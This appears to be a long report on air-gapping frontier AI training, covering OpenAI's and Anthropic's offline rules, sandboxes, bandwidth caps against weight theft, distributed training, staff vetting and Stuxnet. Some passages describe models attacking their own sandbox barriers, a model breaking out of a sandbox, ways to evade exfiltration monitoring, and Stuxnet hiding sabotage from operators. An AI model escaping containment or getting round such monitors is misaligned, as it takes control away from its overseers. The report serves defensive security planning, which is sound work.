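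OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not give a total, but it estimated that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computation needed to run the monitored models. The statement about cost came two months before OpenAI announced the offline rule, so it covers the stronger sandboxes and network controls introduced over the summer and is only indirect evidence of what a stored copy of the web costs.

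Anthropic made similar changes over the same period. It paused higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks. Most RL training had resumed by August 31, but some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring software. As part of a security effort that began in April, Anthropic had also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default.

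After another incident on September 20, OpenAI paused its most advanced training a second time, for 11 days, until October 1. Constantin (2026) gives these dates in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* and reports that Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on October 9. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, so Anthropic's change was narrower than the one OpenAI announced two weeks later.

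OpenAI's October 23 announcement, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, extended the offline approach to all of the company's frontier training. OpenAI cited the current state of alignment research, the limits of its monitoring, and the weak security of the internet's infrastructure. It plans to keep training offline until better safeguards are available.

### Isolating the model and isolating the cluster

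OpenAI did not cut off all outside connections because some monitoring and testing still needs them, Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. Huxiu lists the remaining connections as those that collect performance measurements, record logs and manage authentication (checking who or what is allowed to use a system).

None of these jobs requires the internet. A company can keep logs and measurements on internal servers and run its own authentication system, as operators of classified networks do. OpenAI's explanation is therefore evidence that its current infrastructure depends on outside services, but weaker evidence that every frontier cluster must. Replacing those services could still take a long time, especially if the company had to keep training during the switch.

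Staff access to the cluster may be a bigger obstacle. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting AI data centers off from the internet would mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or wherever else they are. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI заявляє, що більше не навчатиме свої моделі штучного інтелекту* that Adler doubted the security benefit would be worth it for a company that did this alone. His objection applies fully to RAND's isolated network but less to the SL5 Network, whose researchers could work from secure offices elsewhere.

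OpenAI's barriers apply mainly to the model, and the cluster stays connected, so the arrangement is not strictly an air gap. On Linux machines, the model's code runs in a container, which limits the files and programs it can use. The container runs inside a lightweight virtual machine with its own operating system. Firewalls around the physical server limit its network connections, and permission systems limit which cloud services it can use. Software monitors for unauthorized activity, and researchers can pause the run.

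The difference matters most when something goes wrong or when the threat comes from outside.

| Situation | Isolation of the model only | Isolation of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests a live web page | The request fails | The request fails |
| The model breaks out of its sandbox | It may find a working outside connection | It finds no network connection to the outside |
| A spy steals an engineer's password | The spy may be able to log in from abroad | The spy also has to get into a secure building |
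| An engineer needs a new software library | A server may be able to download it | Staff have to inspect it and bring it in |

Using a saved copy of the web mainly reduces the risk that a company loses control of a model during training. It does little to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights, since the thief would use the cluster's other connections. It protects slightly better against sabotage, because the company has time to screen the saved pages and an attacker can't change them once training has started. An attacker can still plant malicious instructions on a public page before staff save it.

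OpenAI tested its barriers by having teams of its strongest models attack them, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found flaws, which OpenAI fixed or reported to the projects that maintain the software. According to Constantin, OpenAI concluded that the models had found no easy way to get out without its monitors noticing, but it expects future models to discover flaws it does not yet know about. This expectation is a reasonable argument for eventually isolating the cluster as well.

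A company that trained its agents on saved pages and simulated sites instead of the live internet would already have solved part of the problem of air-gapping. The agents could keep practicing on the same pages and sites behind an air gap, and staff would only have to bring in new material from time to time.

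## What has to leave: model outputs, weights and traffic between sites

An isolated site could take in text, software and saved web pages for years without sending anything out, but its owner needs customers, so either the model's answers have to leave the site or a copy of its weights has to move to machines that customers can reach. A company that trains one model at several sites also has to send updates between them, and each update can be as large as the model.

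### Three ways to serve customers

The company could keep the weights inside and let only text out. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes how this might work with two data centers. The outer one receives customers' questions and passes them to the inner one, where the model runs. The answers come back over a cable that can carry only a limited amount of data. A hacker who took over the outer data center would find no weights there.

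Questions and answers cross automatically, so this is not an air gap. A malicious question can still reach the model, and malware inside could hide data in the answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends matching every outgoing message to an incoming request, so that the inner machines can't send data unprompted. An attacker could get around this by posing as a customer.

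Alternatively, staff could carry the finished weights to ordinary connected data centers, much as OpenAI delivered a model to Los Alamos. The delivery itself is fairly easy to protect. Staff can encrypt the weights and withhold the key until the chips at the destination prove they are genuine and running approved firmware. Thiergart and colleagues already require the chips in Weight Enclaves to be able to provide this proof, which they call remote attestation.

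The weights are harder to protect after they arrive. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical essay, argues that Anthropic ships its weights to many data centers run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A thief needs to break into only one of them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document, says Anthropic expects its exposure to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. An air gap around training would therefore protect a model's weights only until release, but it would still protect the training code and the next model.

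A company could also isolate only the models it has not released. In August 2026 Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than its best available one and did not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A model like this has no customers, which removes most of the need for an outside connection. The SL5 Network is designed for this case.

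This is probably the most practical of the three arrangements, but the company earns nothing directly from its best model while the model stays inside, and competitors may release theirs in the meantime. Once the company releases the model, it has to choose one of the other two arrangements. The delay could still be valuable if the model spends its first months doing AI research, since a thief who got the weights at release would have missed that period.

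### How the bandwidth cap works

The SL5 standard's hardware cap limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, even if an attacker controls the computers inside. Thiergart and colleagues let each company set the limit based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

Suppose the cap is 1 megabit per second (all figures here are illustrative). A trillion-parameter model of 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 93 days to leave. But at 32 bits per token, the same link could carry about 2.7 billion tokens of text a day. That is 2.7 million for each of a thousand researchers, far more than anyone can read.

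Suppose the company wants to serve a billion users 1,000 tokens each per day. That comes to a trillion tokens, or 32 trillion bits, and requires an average of about 370 megabits per second. At that rate, one terabyte could leave in about six hours. The cap would have to be even higher to handle peak traffic. A cap therefore suits research use much better than mass service.

Dividing the traffic among ten sites would not help much if all ten held the same model. Each site could have a cap one-tenth as high, but an attacker who got into all of them could take a different tenth of the weights from each.

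Anthropic already limits outbound traffic from the connected systems that hold its weights. It announced these "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025, and they allow security software to block unusually large transfers. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to extract the weights before someone noticed. It still listed the controls in August 2026 but has not published the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how much they would slow a theft.

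A cap also does not protect small secrets, since a megabyte of training code would leave in eight seconds at 1 megabit per second. Thieves could halve the 93-day transfer of the weights by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, though this would probably make the model somewhat worse.

### Shrinking the answers

A company can lower the cap by compressing the answers before they leave. Greenblatt suggested putting a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, on both sides of the link. Both copies predict the next token of the answer, and the inner data center sends only enough information to correct the prediction. With arithmetic coding, a token to which the weak model gave probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 0.15 bits for a token with a probability of 90 percent, and about 10 bits for one with a probability of one in a thousand.

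*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A general-purpose weak model compressed the text to 18 percent of the size it would take up as a plain list of token numbers. Versions of the weak model adapted to particular topics compressed it to 9 percent, or roughly 1.4 bits per token. At that rate, the billion users in the example would need about 16 megabits per second instead of 370.

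The team also asked the strong model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible, which brought answers to math and programming problems down to about 3 percent. Customers who wanted a full explanation might not accept such short answers.

Compression helps most against a thief who wants to avoid attention. Using the whole link to steal weights would leave no capacity for customers' answers, and the company would notice the outage, so a careful thief might use only 1 percent of the capacity.

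| Use of the link | Average capacity | Time to steal 1 TB with the whole link | Time with 1 percent of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 25 years |
| A billion users, compressed answers | 16 megabits per second | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| A billion users, uncompressed answers | 370 megabits per second | 6 hours | 25 days |

With compression, even a company serving a model to many users might have enough time to detect a theft, but only if monitoring works and the thief can't use much more than 1 percent. Rinberg made a similar calculation from different assumptions in a companion essay, *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*. He estimated that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text per day and that a frontier model is about the same size, so under a cap, stealing the model would take one day without compression and 10 days with the adapted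 models. A reader replied that the model's size and the daily text from a single data center could each be anywhere from 1 to 10 terabytes.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much more extreme method. A small model attempted a problem and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution. A stronger model answered them, and the small model revised its work. Only the ten answers had to cross the link, because the strong model could run a copy of the small one to get the questions. Among problems that the small model first got wrong and the strong one got right, the small model then solved 23 to 72 percent on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

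Those results overstate how much the ten bits conveyed. On a set of grade-school math problems, the small model recovered 19 percent when it answered its own questions, compared with 23 percent when the strong model answered them. On competition math, the small model did better when it answered its own questions. The strong model also had the correct solution while it answered, which it would not have for a customer's question. The method is far from ready for commercial use.

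Arithmetic coding also requires both copies of the weak model to compute exactly the same probabilities, and small differences between chips can make the rest of a message unreadable. Engineers can probably solve this, but it adds a way for a system to fail when it has to answer millions of people at once.

Greenblatt gave the approach about a 25 percent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to get past a data center's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful line of defense. His more optimistic case assumed that a company's best model would generate about as many tokens in its lifetime as it has parameters. The billion users in the example would generate that many in a day, so his argument is now much stronger for a model with few users than for a popular chatbot.

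### Why training is hard to spread across sites

A company that can't get enough electricity at one location may want to train a single model at several. In the standard method, each site has a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After every step, the sites average their corrections and each applies the result to its copy. If they skipped this, the copies would gradually become different models, and averaging very different models usually gives a poor one.

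These exchanges are huge because each one includes a correction for every parameter. For a trillion-parameter model at two bytes per correction, each site has to send about 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, each site needs to send 800 gigabits per second. At the cap of 1 megabit per second, a single exchange would take half a year.

Because SL5 bans network links between enclaves, sites can exchange updates this large only by courier. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround of one delivery a day, specifically for reinforcement learning (RL). At 20 seconds a step, the sites would have to work alone for 4,320 steps between deliveries.

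Several research groups have developed training methods that exchange updates less often, mainly to save money on networks. The best known is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a fixed number of steps, then sends the total change in its weights. The system averages these changes and makes one larger correction to the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier corrections, which works better than plain averaging.

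Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a newer version that divides the model into 24 pieces and exchanges one at each step, so each piece updates every 24 steps. It needed about one-hundredth of the usual bandwidth and matched standard training on models of up to 9 billion parameters. It also kept working when some chips failed, which was its main purpose.

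Longer intervals make the model worse, at least at small sizes. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with eight copies of a 178-million-parameter model. As the interval rose from 30 steps to 240, DiLoCo's prediction error (its loss on unseen text) rose from 2.950 to 3.008. The paper's own method had a lower error at every interval, but its error also rose, from 2.889 to 2.991. These are increases of 2 to 4 percent, and developers often use a lot of computing power to get improvements of that size.

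Frontier models may cope better, since *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that larger models lost less from infrequent exchanges. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) cites earlier work with intervals of hundreds of steps, models of up to 10 billion parameters and up to 500 times less communication. But a daily courier would mean an interval 18 times longer than the 240 steps in the merging experiment, and researchers have mostly worked on much shorter intervals. *AutoLoCo* (2026), which adjusts the interval during training, cut communication by 27 percent compared with DiLoCo and left longer intervals to future work.

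The courier's travel time makes things worse, because while the disks are on the road, the chips either sit idle or keep training from weights that are about to change. *LACCO* (2026) compared several ways to keep training during an exchange, using a 134-million-parameter model. With 75 steps between exchanges, ordinary DiLoCo reached a loss of 3.016, while a version that applied its updates late reached a worse loss of 3.201.

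More frequent deliveries would help, but at 20 seconds per step, delivering every 240 steps would mean a delivery every 80 minutes. Couriers might manage that between neighboring sites, but not between distant states. The company could also process more data in each step, so that each step took five minutes and a day held only 288. But very large steps usually use data less efficiently, so this would waste some of the extra computing power the company wanted from a second site.

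Even with these methods, the design would not work with a network link. Cutting the original 800 gigabits per second by a factor of 500 still leaves 1.6 gigabits per second, enough to send out 1 terabyte in less than an hour and a half. Any link fast enough for regular updates is also fast enough to carry the weights, so the company would have to rely on encryption and monitoring instead of the bandwidth cap.

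The courier idea looks more plausible for RL, as its authors suggested. Much of RL is generating attempts at tasks, which other sites can do with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Developers normally keep that copy nearly up to date. The system that trained the open model *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, sent out new weights after every training step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a lag of 50 steps reduces quality by less than 2 percent. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) notes that existing systems either limit the lag or change the training method to correct for old data.

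At 20 seconds a step, a day's lag would be far outside that range. But an agent working on a software project may need much longer to finish an attempt. If each training step took 30 minutes, a day's lag would be only 48 steps, close to the 50 in the rule of thumb, although travel in both directions would add to the lag. A company following the SL5 rule would probably have to do its main training run on a single campus, but might be able to use other isolated sites to generate attempts at long tasks.

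## Researchers and organizations working inside isolated networks

An air gap restricts the people who train a model as well as the data that goes into it. Governments have worked this way for decades, so there is fairly good evidence on how long staff security clearances take and some on what secure rooms cost. The evidence on how much isolation slows research is much weaker, mostly impressions from people who have done similar work.

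### A working day inside

An engineer coming in to fix a training job that keeps crashing would have to leave her phone and smartwatch in a locker, because malware on either could record a conversation or send data out by radio. Many hearing aids and insulin pumps raise the same concern because they have wireless links. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, visited nine sites with SCIFs while studying how agencies accommodate staff who have disabilities or need such devices.

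An engineer who sees an unfamiliar error message can search the company's internal copy of the documentation, but not the web. This rule keeps malicious pages off the network and stops searches from leaking information, since an error message pasted into a search engine might reveal which training method the company uses.

If the internal copy doesn't help, she has to walk to a computer with internet access, where she also reads her outside email. Under the SL5 standard, that computer would probably be in a Black Zone, an area with no network path to protected information. Thiergart and colleagues allow Black Zones in the same building as the secure area.

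Suppose a researcher on an isolated network finds a ten-line fix online. Bringing it in as a file would require screening and approval, so she may be tempted to write it down and retype it at her desk. This is safer than carrying in a USB drive, because she can read every line, but it still bypasses the screening.

A researcher on an isolated network can't log in from home if her training job crashes at midnight. SCIFs are the only places where US government staff may store, use or discuss highly classified information, according to GAO. The SL5 standard would let an AI company open a secure office in another city, but not in an employee's home.

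| Rule | Main threat | Main cost to staff |
|---|---|---|
| No phones or wireless devices | Hidden recording, or data leaving by radio | Missed calls and special arrangements for medical devices |
| No access from home | A spy logging in with a stolen password | Commuting, and slower repairs at night |
| No web search | Malicious pages, and searches that reveal secrets | Slower answers to unfamiliar problems |
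| A separate computer for outside mail | Infected attachments reaching the training network | Walking between machines and retyping text |
| Two people for sensitive acts | One employee whom a spy has bribed or threatened | Waiting for a colleague |
| Approval for each file in or out | Poisoned files coming in, or stolen code going out | Waiting for a reviewer |

Software can enforce the two-person rule for some tasks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. In its catalog of security controls, NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the pairs, which makes it harder for two people to conspire. The rule is expensive for rooms staffed around the clock, because keeping two people in one room takes 336 hours of work a week, or more than eight full-time employees before counting vacations and sick leave.

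### How long a clearance takes

A US security clearance is a government decision that someone may have access to classified information. The applicant fills out a long questionnaire, and investigators check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Officials then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a stage called adjudication.

For employees of defense contractors, a first Top Secret clearance took an average of 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. A Secret clearance took 197 days. These were the latest government figures as reported in September 2026 by ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances.

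The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review* (2026) reports that clearances took 205 days for Top Secret and 92 for Secret. These figures are measured, but they are hard to compare with others because the council, which oversees vetting across the government, counted only the fastest 90 percent of cases. They also include a very large number of military recruits, as ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out, so they are a poor guide to how long a contractor's employee will wait.

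Another reason for caution is that GAO found 86 percent of the government timeliness data it analyzed was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 percent or more. Agencies said they had corrected the calculation method that caused most of the errors, starting with fiscal year 2025 data, so the 2026 figures may be more accurate.

An AI company that hired 200 researchers a year and made each wait 243 days would have about 133 people waiting at any time. They could work outside the secure area, but many researchers would probably take jobs elsewhere.

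Government agencies reduce this problem by letting people start after a preliminary check. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. The government wants to complete most preliminary checks for high-risk jobs within 45 days by the end of fiscal year 2028. At that speed, the AI company would have about 25 people waiting. But some people start work before investigators finish checking them, and Thiergart and colleagues would require extra safeguards during that period.

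Clearance times also conflict with the SL5 Task Force's goal that AI companies activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. If a company needed Top Secret clearances and applied only after deciding to isolate its work, the average applicant would still be waiting two months after the deadline.

An AI company can't apply for clearances on its own, either. *The Personnel Vetting Process* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues) explains that a government agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the applicant's job must require access to classified information. A company's own model weights are a commercial secret and don't normally count as classified information, so the company would need a classified government contract or a new legal arrangement.

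The company also has to qualify, and foreign investors can slow this down. ExecutiveGov reports that MITRE found reviews of foreign ownership, control or influence can routinely take more than 40 weeks. Several AI companies have raised money abroad, so their reviews could take longer than clearing their staff.

### What secure rooms cost

Published construction costs for SCIFs are rough estimates from trade publications rather than audited costs. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* says the cost often exceeds $500.

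At those prices, an office for 500 researchers with 150 square feet each would cost between $26 million and $75 million. That total includes what an ordinary office would cost. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts with the price of an ordinary office building and adjusts it for secure construction and security labor.

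A leading AI company could easily afford even a $75 million office, which would add less than 1 percent to the tens of billions of dollars that a full-scale SL5 facility would cost in Nevo's proposal. Office prices are a poor guide to the cost of shielding a data center, though, because a data center needs far more power and cooling, and each cable or pipe that enters has to pass through the shielding. Bisnow also reports that stricter shielding standards are forcing owners of existing SCIFs to make expensive upgrades, so a company that built early might have to pay again.

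Intelligence agencies have looked for ways to move work out of these rooms. MITRE's *The Future of the IC Workplace* (2021) expects that having fewer people inside would reduce building costs, and that working from home would raise productivity and help agencies recruit. *Moving to the Unclassified* (Weinbaum, Chan and colleagues, 2018), which examined seven federal agencies that already worked outside government facilities, also cites benefits for recruitment and retention but warns that the savings might not materialize, because remote work needs its own technology. An AI company would have the same incentive to keep its isolated staff small.

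### How much isolation slows software development

The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated in *Ten Commandments of Software* (2019) that the military typically took 1 to 18 months to start using a piece of code after it was finished. The board's target was less than an hour for customized commercial software and less than a month for software built into real-time hardware. Full automated tests and security audits each typically took two years.

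The delay figures cover the whole department, including software on ordinary networks, so they don't measure how much an air gap slows work. The board blamed much of the delay on budgeting, contracts and paperwork. Programs often waited two years or more for funding, for example. An AI company with an isolated network would not have to adopt the Pentagon's purchasing rules.

Older cost models for secure software disagree too much to offer much help. *Costing the Development of Secure Systems* (Boehm, Colbert and colleagues, 2004) cites one estimate that very high security multiplies the cost by 8, another that puts the factor at 3.43, and a report that careful development reduced overall costs. All of these concern the cost of making software secure, whereas an AI company needs to know the cost of writing ordinary research code in a secure facility.

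Boehm and colleagues also worked through a hypothetical project that shows why a company might isolate only a small part of its work. The project has 1 million lines of ordinary code and 10,000 lines of security-critical code. If the critical code takes twice the usual effort, total effort rises by only about 1 percent. Weight Enclaves follow similar logic, since the strictest rules apply only to work that touches the weights. For AI research, the 1 percent figure is too low if everyone else has to wait for the slow part.

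Contractors for intelligence agencies already divide work in this way. Capgemini, a consulting firm, uses the phrase "Dev Low, Run High" for writing software on an ordinary cloud and handing it to a secure team to run. The firm says this drastically shortens release cycles. But if a problem appears on the secure network, the secure team has to report it to developers who may not be allowed to see the data that caused it. The method also suits AI companies poorly when their code is secret, because the training methods would then be stored on the outside network.

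The results of moving work outside the isolated network depend on which tasks are moved. Booz Allen's *Multi-Class Operations to Power Intelligence Missions* describes one program where employing developers who did not yet have clearances saved money but did not at first make the work more efficient. The firm then looked for short tasks that it could separate cleanly from the rest.

Accounts of AI work inside a SCIF describe the same inconveniences but don't measure them. Precision Federal's *Classified AI Above Secret* lists the loss of remote code reviews, late-night debugging from home and video calls for joint programming. The company sells services to the government, so it has some incentive to emphasize the difficulty. Yonatan Cale, who spent about six years as a developer on an air-gapped network, described the work as annoying but doable.

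| Cost | Figure | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First Top Secret clearance for a contractor's employee | 243 days on average | Measured |
| Workers who start after a preliminary check | About 80 percent | Measured, with incomplete data |
| SCIF construction | $350 to $1,000 per square foot | Trade estimates |
| Putting finished code into use at the Pentagon | 1 to 18 months | An advisory board's typical range, not specific to air gaps |
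| Writing highly secure software | From a net saving to 8 times the usual cost | Conflicting models and reports |
| Doing AI research behind an air gap | No reliable figure | Impressions |

The last row matters most for an AI company. The company could measure it by moving a few teams to an isolated network and comparing the number of experiments they finish with the number finished by similar teams outside it.

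### Vetting an international workforce

Many of the people who build frontier models in the US come from other countries. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated that in July 2023, about 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. The article also reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had undergraduate degrees from China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

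US security clearances are generally open only to citizens. The 70 percent figure overstates how many researchers this rule would exclude, because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. Even so, a company that required a government clearance for everyone on its isolated network could lose a large share of its best staff.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department suddenly required Anthropic to get an export license before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the US. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, including its own foreign employees. The department lifted the restriction on June 30, less than three weeks after imposing it.

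Export law already affects some AI work, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the US legally counts as exporting it to that person's country. Just Security recommends restricting access to the controlled material and investigating each employee in proportion to the harm that person could do, as defense contractors and chipmakers have done for decades. Investigators would consider factors such as regular travel to a country of concern or financial ties there, rather than reject people for their nationality alone.

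The SL5 standard also matches vetting to an employee's access. It assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL). The two lowest levels carry the same obligations, and each level from the third up carries stricter ones.

| Level | Screening and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, baseline company access | Background questionnaire, with periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
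| SenL-2 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references | Notice of travel, and acceptance of two-person authorization |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | The same interviews and intensive monitoring | Special custodian rules, and restrictions after leaving the company |

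Everyone fills out a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, so it can't search intelligence files to see whether a foreign agency has been cultivating an applicant.

State laws add further limits. In California, an employer that uses an outside investigator must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the applicant's written permission and offer a copy of the report, which would be very useful to a spy. According to Just Security, Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* lists monitoring in California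 and Illinois as an unsolved problem, along with how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough on their own to withstand a top-priority state operation. In an updated version of the standard, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* describes two ways to screen people. The first, a formal partnership with the government, would provide the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. The second, a set of five SenL levels, would let companies act without the government but would work much better if agencies shared information.

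NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum from early June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies on security, and lists help with vetting as one possibility. An agency could keep sensitive findings to itself and tell the company only whether it recommends giving someone access. That would avoid showing a suspected spy the evidence, but the company would have to trust a recommendation it could not check.

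Better vetting would reduce the risk from insiders but not remove it. Chelsea Manning had a government clearance when she copied the diplomatic cables from SIPRNet, and an employee who passes every check can still come under pressure later. The standard therefore still applies its rules on two-person access and outgoing files even to custodians.

### AI assistants inside the gap

As AI tools improve, most organizations give up more by isolating their networks. A programmer who relies on an outside model to write code loses much more behind an air gap than one who mainly used the web to look things up.

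An AI developer is in a better position because it can run its own models inside the isolated network. An internal assistant may be more useful than an outside one, since it can read secret code that staff could not safely send to another company. The bandwidth cap would not be much of an obstacle because written answers take up little space.

The replacement would be incomplete. For example, an Anthropic engineer could use the code editor Cursor inside the isolated network only if Anthropic arranged with Cursor's maker to install it there. Each such product would require its own negotiation and its own stream of updates to inspect. Staff would also lose access to competitors' models, which matters more at a company whose own model is not the best at programming. Chips that run an assistant would be unavailable for experiments, though companies already make this tradeoff on connected networks.

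A leading developer can probably avoid most of this extra burden by running its own models. Isolation could become easier still as AI agents take over more of the research, since agents don't commute or need outside email. They would still have to wait for the company to test and sign code before it could run beside the weights, and the delay would slow a fast agent more than it slows a person.

### Preparing before isolation is urgent

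In *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to chief information security officers, Cale proposes that companies start with projects that barely affect anyone's work. For example, they could lay extra network cables in their buildings but leave them unused. Laying cables takes time that a company would not have in an emergency.

Companies could also log which websites consenting employees use and look for a replacement for each one. Wikipedia is easy to replace because anyone can download it. For social media, the company might buy some employees a separate personal computer and see whether they like using it. The log would help identify the specific problems that losing internet access would cause, although employees may visit fewer sites when they know the company is watching.

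Cale's third suggestion is to test secure ways of working with model weights while staff can still use their old methods. Engineers might try submitting code through a review system, complain that it is too slow, and go back to their usual method while the security team improves the system. If the company waited until a threat was urgent, it would have to force everyone to use the first version.

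The same reasoning applies to working from home. A company that starts early can keep allowing it while testing a secure office near employees' homes, whereas one that waits may have to ban it suddenly. These trials are cheap and easy to reverse, which makes them worth doing even for a company that doubts it will ever need an air gap. They would not shorten the wait for clearances or secure chips, so they are only a small part of what SL5 requires.

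Cale wants isolation to protect training methods as well as weights, which means having far more staff work inside the isolated network. He answers the objection that employees would take the methods to their next job by saying that people in the Israeli military kept the secrets on its air-gapped network because they understood why it mattered. AI researchers might do the same, but soldiers face prison for leaking secrets and are rarely recruited by rival militaries.

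A former security professional, writing in an online discussion of RAND's security levels, thought no AI company would ever adopt the SL5 measures. The commenter thought either the isolation requirement or the restrictions on suppliers would be enough to rule them out. The commenter had often told clients that only one approach would give them the security they wanted. The clients usually refused, then adopted something much weaker and treated it as equivalent.

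This is one person's experience, but some recent evidence supports it. OpenAI accepted long training delays in 2026 to improve its security, so companies will tolerate serious disruption after an incident. It isolated its models but left the cluster connected, which is a weaker measure than the one RAND recommends. OpenAI did not present the two as equivalent, and said that complete isolation was not yet feasible.

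Government agencies have accepted isolation for decades, which shows that skilled people will work under these rules. But an AI company, unlike an agency, loses customers to competitors when its software is late, and its researchers can easily leave for a competitor that lets them keep their phones. The commenter's prediction is therefore most plausible for a company acting alone, and less plausible if the government required all frontier developers to follow the same rules.

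## Malware that crossed air gaps, from Stuxnet to USB espionage tools

Secure rooms have strict rules on phones, drives and visitors partly because attackers have repeatedly got malware into isolated networks. In the best-documented cases, the malware arrived on a USB drive or laptop belonging to someone with permission to be there. Damaging an isolated system is easier than stealing from it, because a thief also has to get the data out.

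### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

Stuxnet attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz from about 2007 to 2010. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it. The plant enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas in thousands of centrifuges. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an obsolete design that ran at about 63,000 revolutions per minute and often broke.

Iran connected the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, operated the valves and motors. Engineers programmed the controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. The control systems had no internet connection.

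In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) identified two very different attacks in Stuxnet's code. The older one raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues dated the version containing this attack to November 2007 at the latest and found signs that its development had begun two years earlier.

Because IR-1 centrifuges broke so often, Natanz had valves that could shut off a failing one while the rest of the cascade kept running. Other valves released gas if the pressure rose too far. Stuxnet took over the controllers for this protection system and recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings. It replayed them in a loop during the attack, so the plant appeared to be working normally to operators in the control room.

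Meanwhile, Stuxnet closed valves at both ends of the cascade, so gas flowed in but could not get out. Langner thinks it also changed the calibration of the pressure sensors, which would have kept the relief valves shut. The rising pressure strained the rotors. The code monitored the centrifuges and stopped before the gas turned solid. Solid gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once and made the cause easy to find. Langner concluded that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early, so that the failures would look like more of Iran's usual centrifuge trouble.

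The version that spread in 2009 and 2010 changed the centrifuges' speed instead, but only after finding the right equipment. According to the *Stuxnet Dossier*, published by the security company Symantec in 2011, Stuxnet searched for a particular Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed. The converters had to come from either a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer. Stuxnet then monitored them for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz (cycles per second).

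After that, Stuxnet commanded the motors to speed up to 84,600 revolutions per minute, about a third above normal, in a 15-minute attack. About 27 days later, it commanded them to slow almost to a stop and speed up again, which took 50 minutes. Each time a rotor passes through certain speeds, it vibrates and can break. Stuxnet kept alternating between the two routines, with 27 days of normal operation in between.

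Langner found that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only in the pressure attack, although many accounts say it did so during the speed attack. During the speed attack, the later version suspended the controller's normal program. The speed stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, so any screen that displayed it would have kept showing the last normal value. This was cruder than a replay but probably sufficient, because centrifuge speed is normally constant. Langner noted that staff in the hall could have heard the speed change if they had taken off their ear protection.

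Stuxnet also hid its changes from engineers who inspected a controller. It replaced a file in the Siemens programming software, so the software no longer displayed the malicious code.

### How it got into Natanz

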